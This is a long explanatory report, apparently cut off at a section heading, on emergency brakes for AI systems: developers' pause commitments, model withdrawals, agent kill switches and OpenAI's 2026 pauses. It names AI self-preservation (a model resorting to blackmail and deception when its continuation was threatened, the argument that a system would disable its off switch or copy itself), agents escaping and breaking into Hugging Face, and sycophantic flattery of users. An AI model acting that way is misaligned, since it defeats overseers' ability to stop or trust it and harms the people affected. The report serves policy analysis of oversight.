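# Emergency brakes for AI systems: what developers had built by 2025, what they cover, and how they held up in 2026

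## What an emergency brake for an AI system is

An emergency brake for an AI system is any means, prepared in advance, of quickly stopping the system or its development. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have promised or built several kinds. Some have promised in writing to stop developing a model if its risks become too high. Some can withdraw a released model, stop a piece of software mid-task, or freeze an experiment on their own machines. Newspapers, vendors and legislators tend to call any of these a "kill switch", which causes confusion because a company can have one kind without the others.

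### What runs when a model runs

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until it is run. To run it, an operator loads the weights onto specialised chips, often in several machines because the largest models do not fit into one, and starts a program called an inference engine, which takes in text and computes a reply. A popular service runs many copies of the same model in several data centres, and routing software sends each request to a copy with spare capacity. Users of a hosted model reach those copies over the internet and never hold the weights. If the model is open-weight, the developer publishes the file and anyone can download and run it.

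An agent adds a program that connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a company's payment system. The program runs in a loop: it sends the model the task and the results so far, the model replies with an action, and the program carries out the action and sends back the result. The weights may sit on the developer's servers while the loop, with its passwords, runs on a customer's computer, so someone can stop either one without stopping the other. OpenAI's Control Room, a system for halting research jobs that the company announced in November 2026, acts on the model's side. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), the inference engine checks with Control Room before it answers a job's request. Once a person or a monitoring system triggers a stop, the engine refuses the job's requests, but the job's own code keeps running.

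In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, Scientific American, September 2026), Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley compares AI to a factory, where one big switch shuts off every machine. He thinks such a switch for AI is still more of an aspiration. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, September 2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a company can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many computers and no single plug powers them all. The Indian Express (2026) adds that data centres have backup systems that preserve workloads through an outage, which is what pulling a plug would cause.

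This objection is weaker when the developer controls the servers. Every request passes through the developer's own software, which can refuse requests in all the data centres at once, so the developer does not need a plug. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge shutdown relatively straightforward as long as the system stays inside data centres. They are unsure that anyone could do it at all once copies have spread to personal computers. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, similarly told Hall that a local cutoff is technically trivial and a global one almost impossible. An emergency brake therefore depends less on how many machines run the copies than on whether the person holding the brake controls those machines.

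### Four things a brake can stop

A company can stop developing a model, which means it no longer trains or improves the model. Managers make this decision, usually based on test results, and users can still use the models the company has already released. A pause commitment is a written promise to stop development under stated conditions.

A company can also withdraw a released model, in whole or in part. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts the options for hosted models into five groups. The developer can block particular users, cap how often people use the model, remove features (such as customers' ability to retrain it), forbid certain applications, or shut the model down. In this scheme, shutdown can mean taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines, destroying the model, or barring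 its return until independent reviewers approve. A common middle course is rollback, where the developer replaces the model with an earlier version for everyone.

To stop a single agent, the customer or the software vendor ends its task and revokes its access to tools. The underlying model keeps serving other users.

The remaining target for a brake is an internal run at the developer. Laboratories train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, often using tools, and is rewarded for success. They also test unreleased models and use them for their own work. An internal run can involve a more capable model than any on the market, with fewer safeguards around it. Withdrawing a public product would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, because they were under test. The Indian Express reports that they ran without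 guardrails because they were being tested.

### What can go wrong

People may misuse a model that works as designed. Barnett and colleagues give the examples of designing new bioweapons and carrying out large cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer can block the culprits if it knows who they are. Otherwise it has to restrict people who have done nothing wrong. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which journalists discover agents running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The developer lowers the hourly request limit for all customers except those it had already approved as critical to safety, such as emergency services. This slows the campaign but doesn't end it, and identifying the people behind it takes months of further work.

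A model can malfunction without anyone misusing it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues cite both as evidence that companies do withdraw faulty models, but they note that these cases were easy because hardly anyone had built anything on the models yet. They worry that a company will hesitate longer to withdraw a model that thousands of other products depend on.

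Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sets out the theoretical argument that a system can achieve little of its objective, whatever that is, once it is switched off. A sufficiently capable system would therefore disable its off switch early or copy itself to other machines. This argument concerns superintelligent systems and doesn't establish how existing models behave. However, the Indian Express recounts research Anthropic published in 2025, in which the company's top model at the time resorted to blackmail and deception when its own continuation was threatened. This behaviour is far from defeating a data centre's controls, but it means that designers of a brake cannot assume the system will stay passive while someone uses the brake.

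The last failure is theft or copying of the weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model, and the original developer's controls do not work on the copy. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the general point that nobody else can switch off AI systems held by malicious actors. A leaked model can also be used to attack other companies' models. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, people use one company's leaked model to devise attacks that defeat the filters on a second company's hosted model. The second company considers keeping its service open to approved customers but concludes that the attackers could hijack those accounts, so it withdraws its model from everyone while the leaked model keeps running.

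### What to ask of a brake

A person or an automated system has to trigger the brake. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers where a failure would unfold too fast for people to respond, or where a company wants to be sure that it acts on a threshold it set earlier. They favour manual triggers where monitoring may miss the problem or the decision needs thought. Both kinds depend on detecting the problem. When the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike launched an "AI Kill Switch" for agents in November 2026, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, remarked that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it", according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. Companies may also be unwilling to use a brake. Vermeer told Hall that they have poor incentives to use even a switch that is trivial to build, because a shutdown interrupts their operations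 and lets competitors gain ground. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School argued in the same article that a company cannot make such a system work unless it has settled its policies in advance.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. An agent may already have sent messages that people acted on, or passed its output to other systems, and switching it off does not reverse any of that. The paper also notes that the simple case for an off switch assumes that people identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. This last assumption gets weaker as dependence on AI grows. Shutting down a model that helps run power grids or the financial system does harm of its own, so O'Brien and colleagues want developers to arrange fallbacks with customers beforehand.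 The brake can also become a hazard, because a hacker who takes control of it can turn off a service that people need.

Speed figures for a brake need a stated starting point. OpenAI says Control Room takes at most 35 seconds to stop a job, but ETV Bharat makes clear that this is counted from when the instruction arrives. The figure excludes the time needed to notice the trouble and decide to act, which could be far longer.

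Whether anyone has tried the brake also matters a great deal. A promise to build one is very weak evidence that it will work. A finished mechanism is stronger evidence, and a drill is stronger still, though staff may know about the drill in advance. Use in a real incident is the strongest evidence available, but it mostly applies to incidents of the same kind.

### The Seoul commitments and the "kill switch" label

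The "kill switch" that made headlines in 2024 was a promise about company decisions. On 21 May that year, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Samsung Electronics and Naver (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China).

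*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, lists eight voluntary undertakings. Each company would assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain what it would do if a model reached those thresholds. It would publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The fourth undertaking includes the sentence that made headlines, in which the companies commit, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply mitigations that keep the risks below the thresholds.

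Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may define them by the model's abilities, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model is used. The text sets out no method or time limit for shutting off a running model. It also does not mention recalling a model that is already on sale, although a company could read the promise not to "deploy" as covering recalls.

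Associated Press' *AI companies pledge to develop tech safely at AI summit* (2024) described the companies as promising to pull the plug on their systems if they could not rein in the most extreme risks. NBC Los Angeles' *Tech giants pledge AI safety commitments* and Fortune's *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’* (Sloan, 2024) both used "kill switch" in their headlines. But the Fortune article explained that the phrase meant a policy of halting development, that the agreement had no legal weight and no specific thresholds, and that competitors who had not signed were free to ignore it. In the British government's release, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise and said that regulation would have to accompany it.

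MLex (2025) reported that four more companies (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai) had joined by February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025. People have since applied the label to quite different things, including CrowdStrike's product and a bill in the US Congress.

### One faulty agent

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent on a hosted model and connects it to the refund system. After a careless change to the retailer's instructions, the agent starts refunding anyone who complains.

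The retailer can stop the agent in more than one way. CrowdStrike's tool, as Cybernews describes it, can terminate an agent, prevent it from launching again, and cut off its network access. Termination alone may not last, because many companies run software that automatically restarts crashed programs, but blocking the relaunch prevents this. Cutting off network access could leave the agent running on its machine but unable to reach the refund system. None of these measures reverses refunds the agent has already paid.

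The developer could instead withdraw the model. That would also stop the agent, but it would shut down every other product built on the same model, and nearly all of those work properly. Rolling the model back to an earlier version probably would not stop the refunds, because the fault lies in the retailer's instructions and the older model would receive the same ones. Pausing the developer's internal runs would stop the training of its next model but would not affect the retailer's agent, and halting development would not stop the refunds either. If the retailer had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, the developer could not stop the agent by any of these means, and the retailer would have to stop it.

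## Promises to halt development or deployment

A pause commitment usually takes effect when a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the company lacks adequate safeguards, even if nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, based on a concept from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies have since published policies of this kind.

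### From a test to a halt

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, staff begin with a quick check on whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one they examined thoroughly. One criterion is a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which means that the model improves on relevant tests by as much as if Anthropic had used four times the computing power to train its predecessor. The other is six months of improvements in prompting, tools and fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples), after which Anthropic examines a model again even if it has not trained a new one. A model that meets neither criterion needs no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, orders it.

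The thorough examination should take about a month. Staff work out who could cause a catastrophe with the model and how, then test whether the model has the skills such a plan would need. They have to assume that someone may steal the weights or bypass the model's refusals, so they test versions without safety training. They also informally estimate whether the results will get worse before the next round of testing.

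In 2025 Anthropic compared the results with four thresholds. Two concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed the lower one if it significantly helped people with a basic technical degree, and the higher one if it substantially helped a state weapons programme. The other two concerned AI research. A model crossed the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it brought two years of ordinary progress in one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so the higher threshold meant growth of 35², or roughly a thousandfold, in one year. Anthropic set no threshold for hacking and promised only to keep assessing it, so extreme hacking ability alone would not have triggered a pause under the 2025 text.

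If Anthropic cannot show that a model is well below a threshold, it treats the model as above it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make this decision. If they choose to deploy, they first tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy.

When a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic first checks whether it has the required safeguards against misuse by customers and against theft of the weights. If both are in place, it can deploy the model and train stronger ones. If either is missing, it may use interim measures that give the same level of assurance but are quicker to set up, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. Anthropic promises to replace the model with a weaker one, or to delete the weights if theft is the problem, only if these measures also fall short. It expected such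 steps to be rare.

Anthropic promised to pause training of any model at least as capable as the one that needs protection, but only until it had secured the weights against theft. According to a footnote, training can then continue even if Anthropic still cannot prevent customers from misusing the model. The company also promised to rehearse incidents, including a pause in training. In the passages METR quotes from the other eleven policies, no developer promises to rehearse a pause.

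OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) contains a blunter promise to halt. It covers three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), each with two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, and in all three areas OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

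OpenAI also starts with automated tests. If the scores pass a preset level, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group can declare the threshold crossed or ask for a deeper study. The group only advises. According to a passage METR quotes, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. A board committee oversees these decisions.

Some of OpenAI's definitions would take a long time to confirm. A model counts as Critical for self-improvement if it brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. By then, the acceleration that worries OpenAI would be well under way. The framework gives an earlier sign, a research agent better than any human scientist, but doesn't explain how to recognise one.

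Read literally, the word "specified" allows OpenAI to resume once it has written down which safeguards would suffice. But another passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, which suggests that they must also be working. AI Lab Watch's review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearer than the old one but objected that OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work. It therefore concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

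### What twelve companies had promised by December 2025

METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve published policies and conditions for halting development in eight. It found both in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, only deployment conditions in those of Amazon, xAI and Naver, only development conditions in those of Magic and NVIDIA, and neither in Cohere's. The table sets out the clauses, using METR's quotations for every company except Anthropic and OpenAI.

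| Company | Trigger | What stops | How the company can go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It cannot show that a model is well below a weapons or AI-research threshold, and it lacks the safeguards | Deployment; training of equally capable models while the weights are insecure | Use interim measures; lower the requirements if a rival ignores them |
| OpenAI | High or Critical ability in one of three areas | Deployment at High; development at Critical | Specify and apply safeguards; lower them if a rival ignores them |
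| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level", for example in weapons, hacking or AI research | Development or deployment, by implication | Judge the mitigations adequate; match the security of similar models elsewhere |
| Meta | The model significantly helps with a catastrophic scenario (High) or uniquely enables one (Critical) | Release at High; development at Critical | Reduce the risk; find that other barriers to catastrophe remain |
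| Microsoft | A risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Development and deployment | Wait for better mitigations |
| Amazon | A critical ability in weapons, hacking or AI research that its safeguards do not contain | Deployment | Add safeguards |
| xAI | The model fails numerical tests | Deployment | Bring the scores within the limits |
| G42 | It cannot reach the required level of misuse safeguards or of security | Deployment for the former; development of new capabilities for the latter | Reach the level |
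| Magic | Coding scores pass a set mark before its danger tests are ready, or a risk passes a "red-line" | Development | Finish the tests; contain the ability |
| NVIDIA | "When necessary" | Development | No condition given |
| Naver | Safeguards have not proved effective | Deployment | Prove that they work |
| Cohere | None | Nothing | Not applicable |

The statements in METR's tally differ widely. Microsoft's is among the plainest, saying that the company "will pause development and deployment" if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. NVIDIA refers to mechanisms for pausing development but gives no test for when to use them. In the passages METR counts for Google DeepMind, the company lists examples of conditions under which it would consider the risk acceptable "for further development or deployment". It doesn't promise to stop otherwise, though METR takes the passages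 to mean that it would. That reading is fair, but the list is open-ended, and one of its examples lets the company decide that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

xAI is unusual in giving numbers. It will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than one in twenty forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and if its dishonesty rate is below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often models lie. An outsider with access to the model could check figures like these, which is an advantage over a phrase like "sufficiently mitigate". But a threshold can be precise and still undemanding, and a model that lied in 49% of the MASK tests would pass. Magic, a small developer of coding models, also uses a number: once a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Magic has to have a full set of danger tests ready before it develops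 the model much further. Its halt can therefore start because the company doesn't yet know whether the model is dangerous.

Amazon, xAI and Naver promise only to hold back deployment. A company can keep such a promise while still training a model it considers too dangerous to sell and letting its own staff use it. The Hugging Face break-in shows that this gap is serious.

When a model reaches the Critical level, Meta pauses development, reduces the risk as far as it can, and investigates whether other barriers to a catastrophe remain, such as a plotter's need for a laboratory. If it finds one, Meta updates its list of scenarios, runs its assessments again and may move the model to a lower level. Otherwise, development stays paused until the company finds adequate mitigations.

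Companies often don't make clear who decides whether to halt. Anthropic and OpenAI name the people responsible, but the halting clauses METR quotes from the other companies mostly just use "we". California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. This gives the promises some legal force, though each company still writes its own framework.

### What a rival's behaviour changes

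In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each reserved the right to relax their requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent protection. Anthropic said in a footnote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed a threshold without comparable safeguards, or was about to, and that developer's actions posed a serious risk for the world. It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. If it lowered the safeguards, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

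OpenAI attached more conditions, which it summarised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of the 2025 version. To relax its own rules, it would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had developed or released such a system, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. Google DeepMind's clause has a similar effect, since the company can treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to comparable models. Meta's word "uniquely" may also have this effect, because Meta could argue that its model does not uniquely enable an attack if a competitor's model already enables the same one.

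The argument for these clauses is reasonable. If a dangerous ability is already on the market, a company that holds back prevents little harm and gives up income and influence. But the promises weaken if every company reasons this way. OpenAI's last condition requires it only to be more careful than its careless rival, so the required standard falls as the rival's does. The promises would be weakest in a close race, when commercial pressure against stopping is greatest.

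### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to stop whenever its own safeguards fall short. Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes a separate, more modest set of plans that it expects to carry out whatever others do.

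Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

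An appendix describes when Anthropic would still delay. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it would hold back development and deployment until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed that it had a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it would delay until it had matched them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up but not necessarily a delay.

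Anthropic sets a high bar for "highly capable", with a working definition of a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. For models that fall short of that level but could help people make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards, and the appendix does not provide for a delay.

The new policy therefore does not require a pause in a close race where at least one serious competitor is careless. Under the 2025 text, Anthropic would have had to pause in that situation or openly invoke its footnote. Its argument about a lone pause is plausible, but the clause about matching competitors has a weakness. If every developer adopted it, they could all be careless without any of them breaking a promise. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

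In exchange, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report with its reasons for judging that a model's benefits justify its risks. For some Risk Reports it promises an outside reviewer, who can publish disagreements. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. These duties may help outsiders see a danger coming, but they don't oblige the company to stop. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, keeps the appendix on competitors.

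### Whether OpenAI's own rules required a halt in July 2026

The sharpest dispute over a pause commitment followed the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had only recently released, and on a stronger model that it had not released. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Fortune, 25 July), Nolan (2026) quotes several experts who thought the models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If they had, the framework required OpenAI to halt their development.

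A model reaches that threshold if it can, without human help, find unknown software flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the models had operated on their own over a weekend and chained together several previously unknown flaws.

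Johnson also acknowledged that OpenAI could disagree, because the flaws the models used may not have covered "all severity levels". A strict reader might require an attack that takes control of an operating system at the deepest level. This objection applies only to the first route to Critical. To reject the second, OpenAI would have to argue that the attack was not new or that its targets were not well defended. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if the incident did not count, OpenAI owed the public a much fuller explanation of how the threshold works.

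OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review. OpenAI gave a partial answer on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), where it wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. The post does not name the other, unreleased model that Calvin had asked about or explain how the break-in affected the assessment. OpenAI later described Astra, a different model, as the first it had designated Critical, so it evidently never gave the unreleased model that rating.

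The critics' reading seems at least as natural as OpenAI's, but nobody outside the company can settle the question, because OpenAI both writes the definition and applies it. OpenAI's measurements are also open to doubt. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, and that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The same underestimate would make OpenAI's judgment of whether the model had reached Critical unreliable.

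This was the second such dispute of the year. In February, Nolan writes, critics accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. The framework calls for protection against misaligned behaviour (a model working against its developer's intentions) when the company uses a High model widely in-house. OpenAI replied that this applied only to models that can also work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The framework's list of required safeguards contains no such exception, but its description of the risk refers to hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Johnson argued in July that the exception could no longer apply, since the models that attacked Hugging Face had worked alone for days.

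### What OpenAI paused in the summer of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work that summer in several overlapping pauses. The first began immediately after the Hugging Face incident, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), when the company stopped running frontier models on its research machines wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a restricted way of executing code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

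It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to gather evidence about whether the large run would be safe.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Critical is a written threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*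 (2026) suggests that it may be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, with priority given to safety and alignment research. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was a good time to slow down, and Mia Glaese, who leads safety work there, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

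Ten days later OpenAI restarted the large run. It announced the restart on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), the same post in which it formally designated Astra as Critical, a label that is supposed to halt development. By then the run, the largest of those delayed, had been going for four days. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, but it considered Astra's safeguards good enough for release and planned to make the model available soon.

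Whether this amounts to the halt that OpenAI had promised again depends on the meaning of "specified". OpenAI could argue that it did what the framework required before reaching a formal finding, because it set out stricter controls as soon as it suspected Critical ability and allowed only work that met them. It had also promised in 2025 to start on safeguards early if a model looked likely to cross a threshold, and it did. But readers of "halt further development" would expect work on the model to stop, and some training and testing of Astra continued. If a company can satisfy the clause by writing new rules on the day it raises the alarm, work that already meets those rules may never have to stop.

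OpenAI tied only one pause directly to a threshold, the one covering Astra work that fell below the new security bar. It attributed the others partly to the Hugging Face incident, but the framework prescribes a halt for dangerous abilities, not for break-ins. OpenAI chose to make those pauses and chose when to end them. They are mildly encouraging evidence that it is willing to stop work even when that sets it back. They are much weaker evidence about the written promise, which had little to do with the longest delay. The dates and extent of the pauses also come from OpenAI itself.

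### OpenAI's plan to replace its framework

On 18 August OpenAI also announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* calls this a rewrite, made because models were now approaching or reaching thresholds OpenAI had mostly imagined in 2023. The Next Web reports that in July OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team, which was responsible for the framework, and described the move as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing.

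In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but on 1 September 2026 it placed Astra at that level using the April 2025 definition. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework two weeks earlier, and it said that it intended to involve outside organisations as its approach developed. Until OpenAI publishes a new version, the instruction to halt at Critical remains its published rule, and the Astra case is the main guide to how the company interprets it.

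## Withdrawing a model that is already in use

Halting development does not change the models people already use. When one of those goes wrong, the developer has to change or withdraw a live service. The developer of a hosted model can do anything from editing a few lines of instructions to taking the model offline.

### What each measure stops

The quickest change is often to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer's software adds to every conversation. The edit changes a chatbot's behaviour for all users without altering the model's weights. However, the model may not follow the new instructions reliably. Companies that build products on the model usually write their own system prompts, so the edit doesn't reach those products.

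A rollback removes whatever faults the latest training introduced, along with any improvements. It doesn't help if the older version has the same fault. The developer also needs to have kept the older version working and to have enough machines to run it for all users.

Switching off one feature is a narrower step than withdrawing the whole model. Suppose a model that can browse the web starts following malicious instructions hidden in web pages. If the developer switches off browsing, the model can no longer read those pages, but it can still answer from what it learned in training. Customers who have connected the model to their own browsers keep that connection, because their software fetches the pages.

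The developer can also tighten its filters. These are often classifiers, smaller AI models that check requests and replies and block the ones that look dangerous. A stricter filter leaves most of the service running but blocks more harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company blocks some cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past the filter still reaches nothing dangerous. A filter can miss an attack it wasn't trained to recognise.

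Blocking the accounts of people who misuse a model doesn't affect other users, but those people may open new accounts or switch to another company's model. Developers can also block whole regions, typically by internet address or billing details. Users can disguise both, and neither is evidence enough to establish a person's nationality.

Taking the model offline stops all new requests to it. Work already done, such as code that customers have installed, stays in place. A customer's agent may fail halfway through a job, for instance after charging a buyer but before placing the order. Customers who have prepared a substitute can switch to it, and the rest have to do without the work the model was doing for them.

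### What developers have said they would do

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has published an unusually explicit shutdown clause. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI (2025) lists steps it may take if it learns of an imminent threat of serious harm, including loss of control. It may notify law enforcement and cut off the users involved. If leaving a system running would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the likelihood of a catastrophic event, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" until it has a more targeted response.

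The word "may" means that xAI is describing what it could do. The word "unjustifiably" implies that some increase in the chance of a catastrophe could be justified, but xAI doesn't explain what would justify it. The bar is also high, since the framework elsewhere defines catastrophic misuse as causing more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. xAI does not set a time limit, mention a rehearsal or name the person who would decide. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the framework as a whole does very little to reduce risk. That criticism seems fair for the shutdown clause if one reads the clause as a commitment.

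In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) kept the clause but replaced "a catastrophic event" with "a risk". xAI can now invoke it over much smaller dangers but still doesn't have to. Elsewhere in the new version, xAI makes a firmer promise to proceed with the development, sale or use of a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Read literally, this covers models already in use, although xAI itself judges the risks.

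Anthropic's 2025 promise to withdraw a model it could not make safe was firmer than xAI's, because the text METR quotes uses "will" where xAI's uses "may". Anthropic could bring the model back once its safeguards met the required standard. For models above a danger threshold, Anthropic also had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in catastrophic risk.

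The other large developers are vaguer. Microsoft's promise to pause deployment could include a recall, but the company doesn't mention one, saying only that it monitors abuse and applies remedies "as appropriate". Amazon describes procedures for escalating reported safety incidents and fixing jailbreaks. Google DeepMind lists account moderation and patching jailbreaks among its possible safeguards, and may revise its written safety argument after a release if monitoring turns up problems. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend different conditions for a deployment. In the passages on deployment that METR quotes, none of these four companies describes taking a running model offline. This is weak evidence that they couldn't do it, because OpenAI has withdrawn a model version from all its users.

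### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a timetable for the release and rollback of a ChatGPT update. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored user feedback and its own data for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company edited the system prompt to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model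 update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that on Tuesday Sam Altman announced that free users were back on the old version and that paying users would follow later that day. This is good evidence that OpenAI can replace a model for hundreds of millions of people, although the rollback took about twice as long as the Future of Life Institute's test of a global rollback allows.

Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, so OpenAI released it. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when those concerns are hard to quantify.

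OpenAI tests potentially frontier models for the ability to help with weapons and cyberattacks before releasing them, so the missing sycophancy test does not show that it would miss these more dangerous abilities. But any developer could make the same mistake with a danger it hasn't thought to test for.

### xAI's restriction of Grok, July 2025

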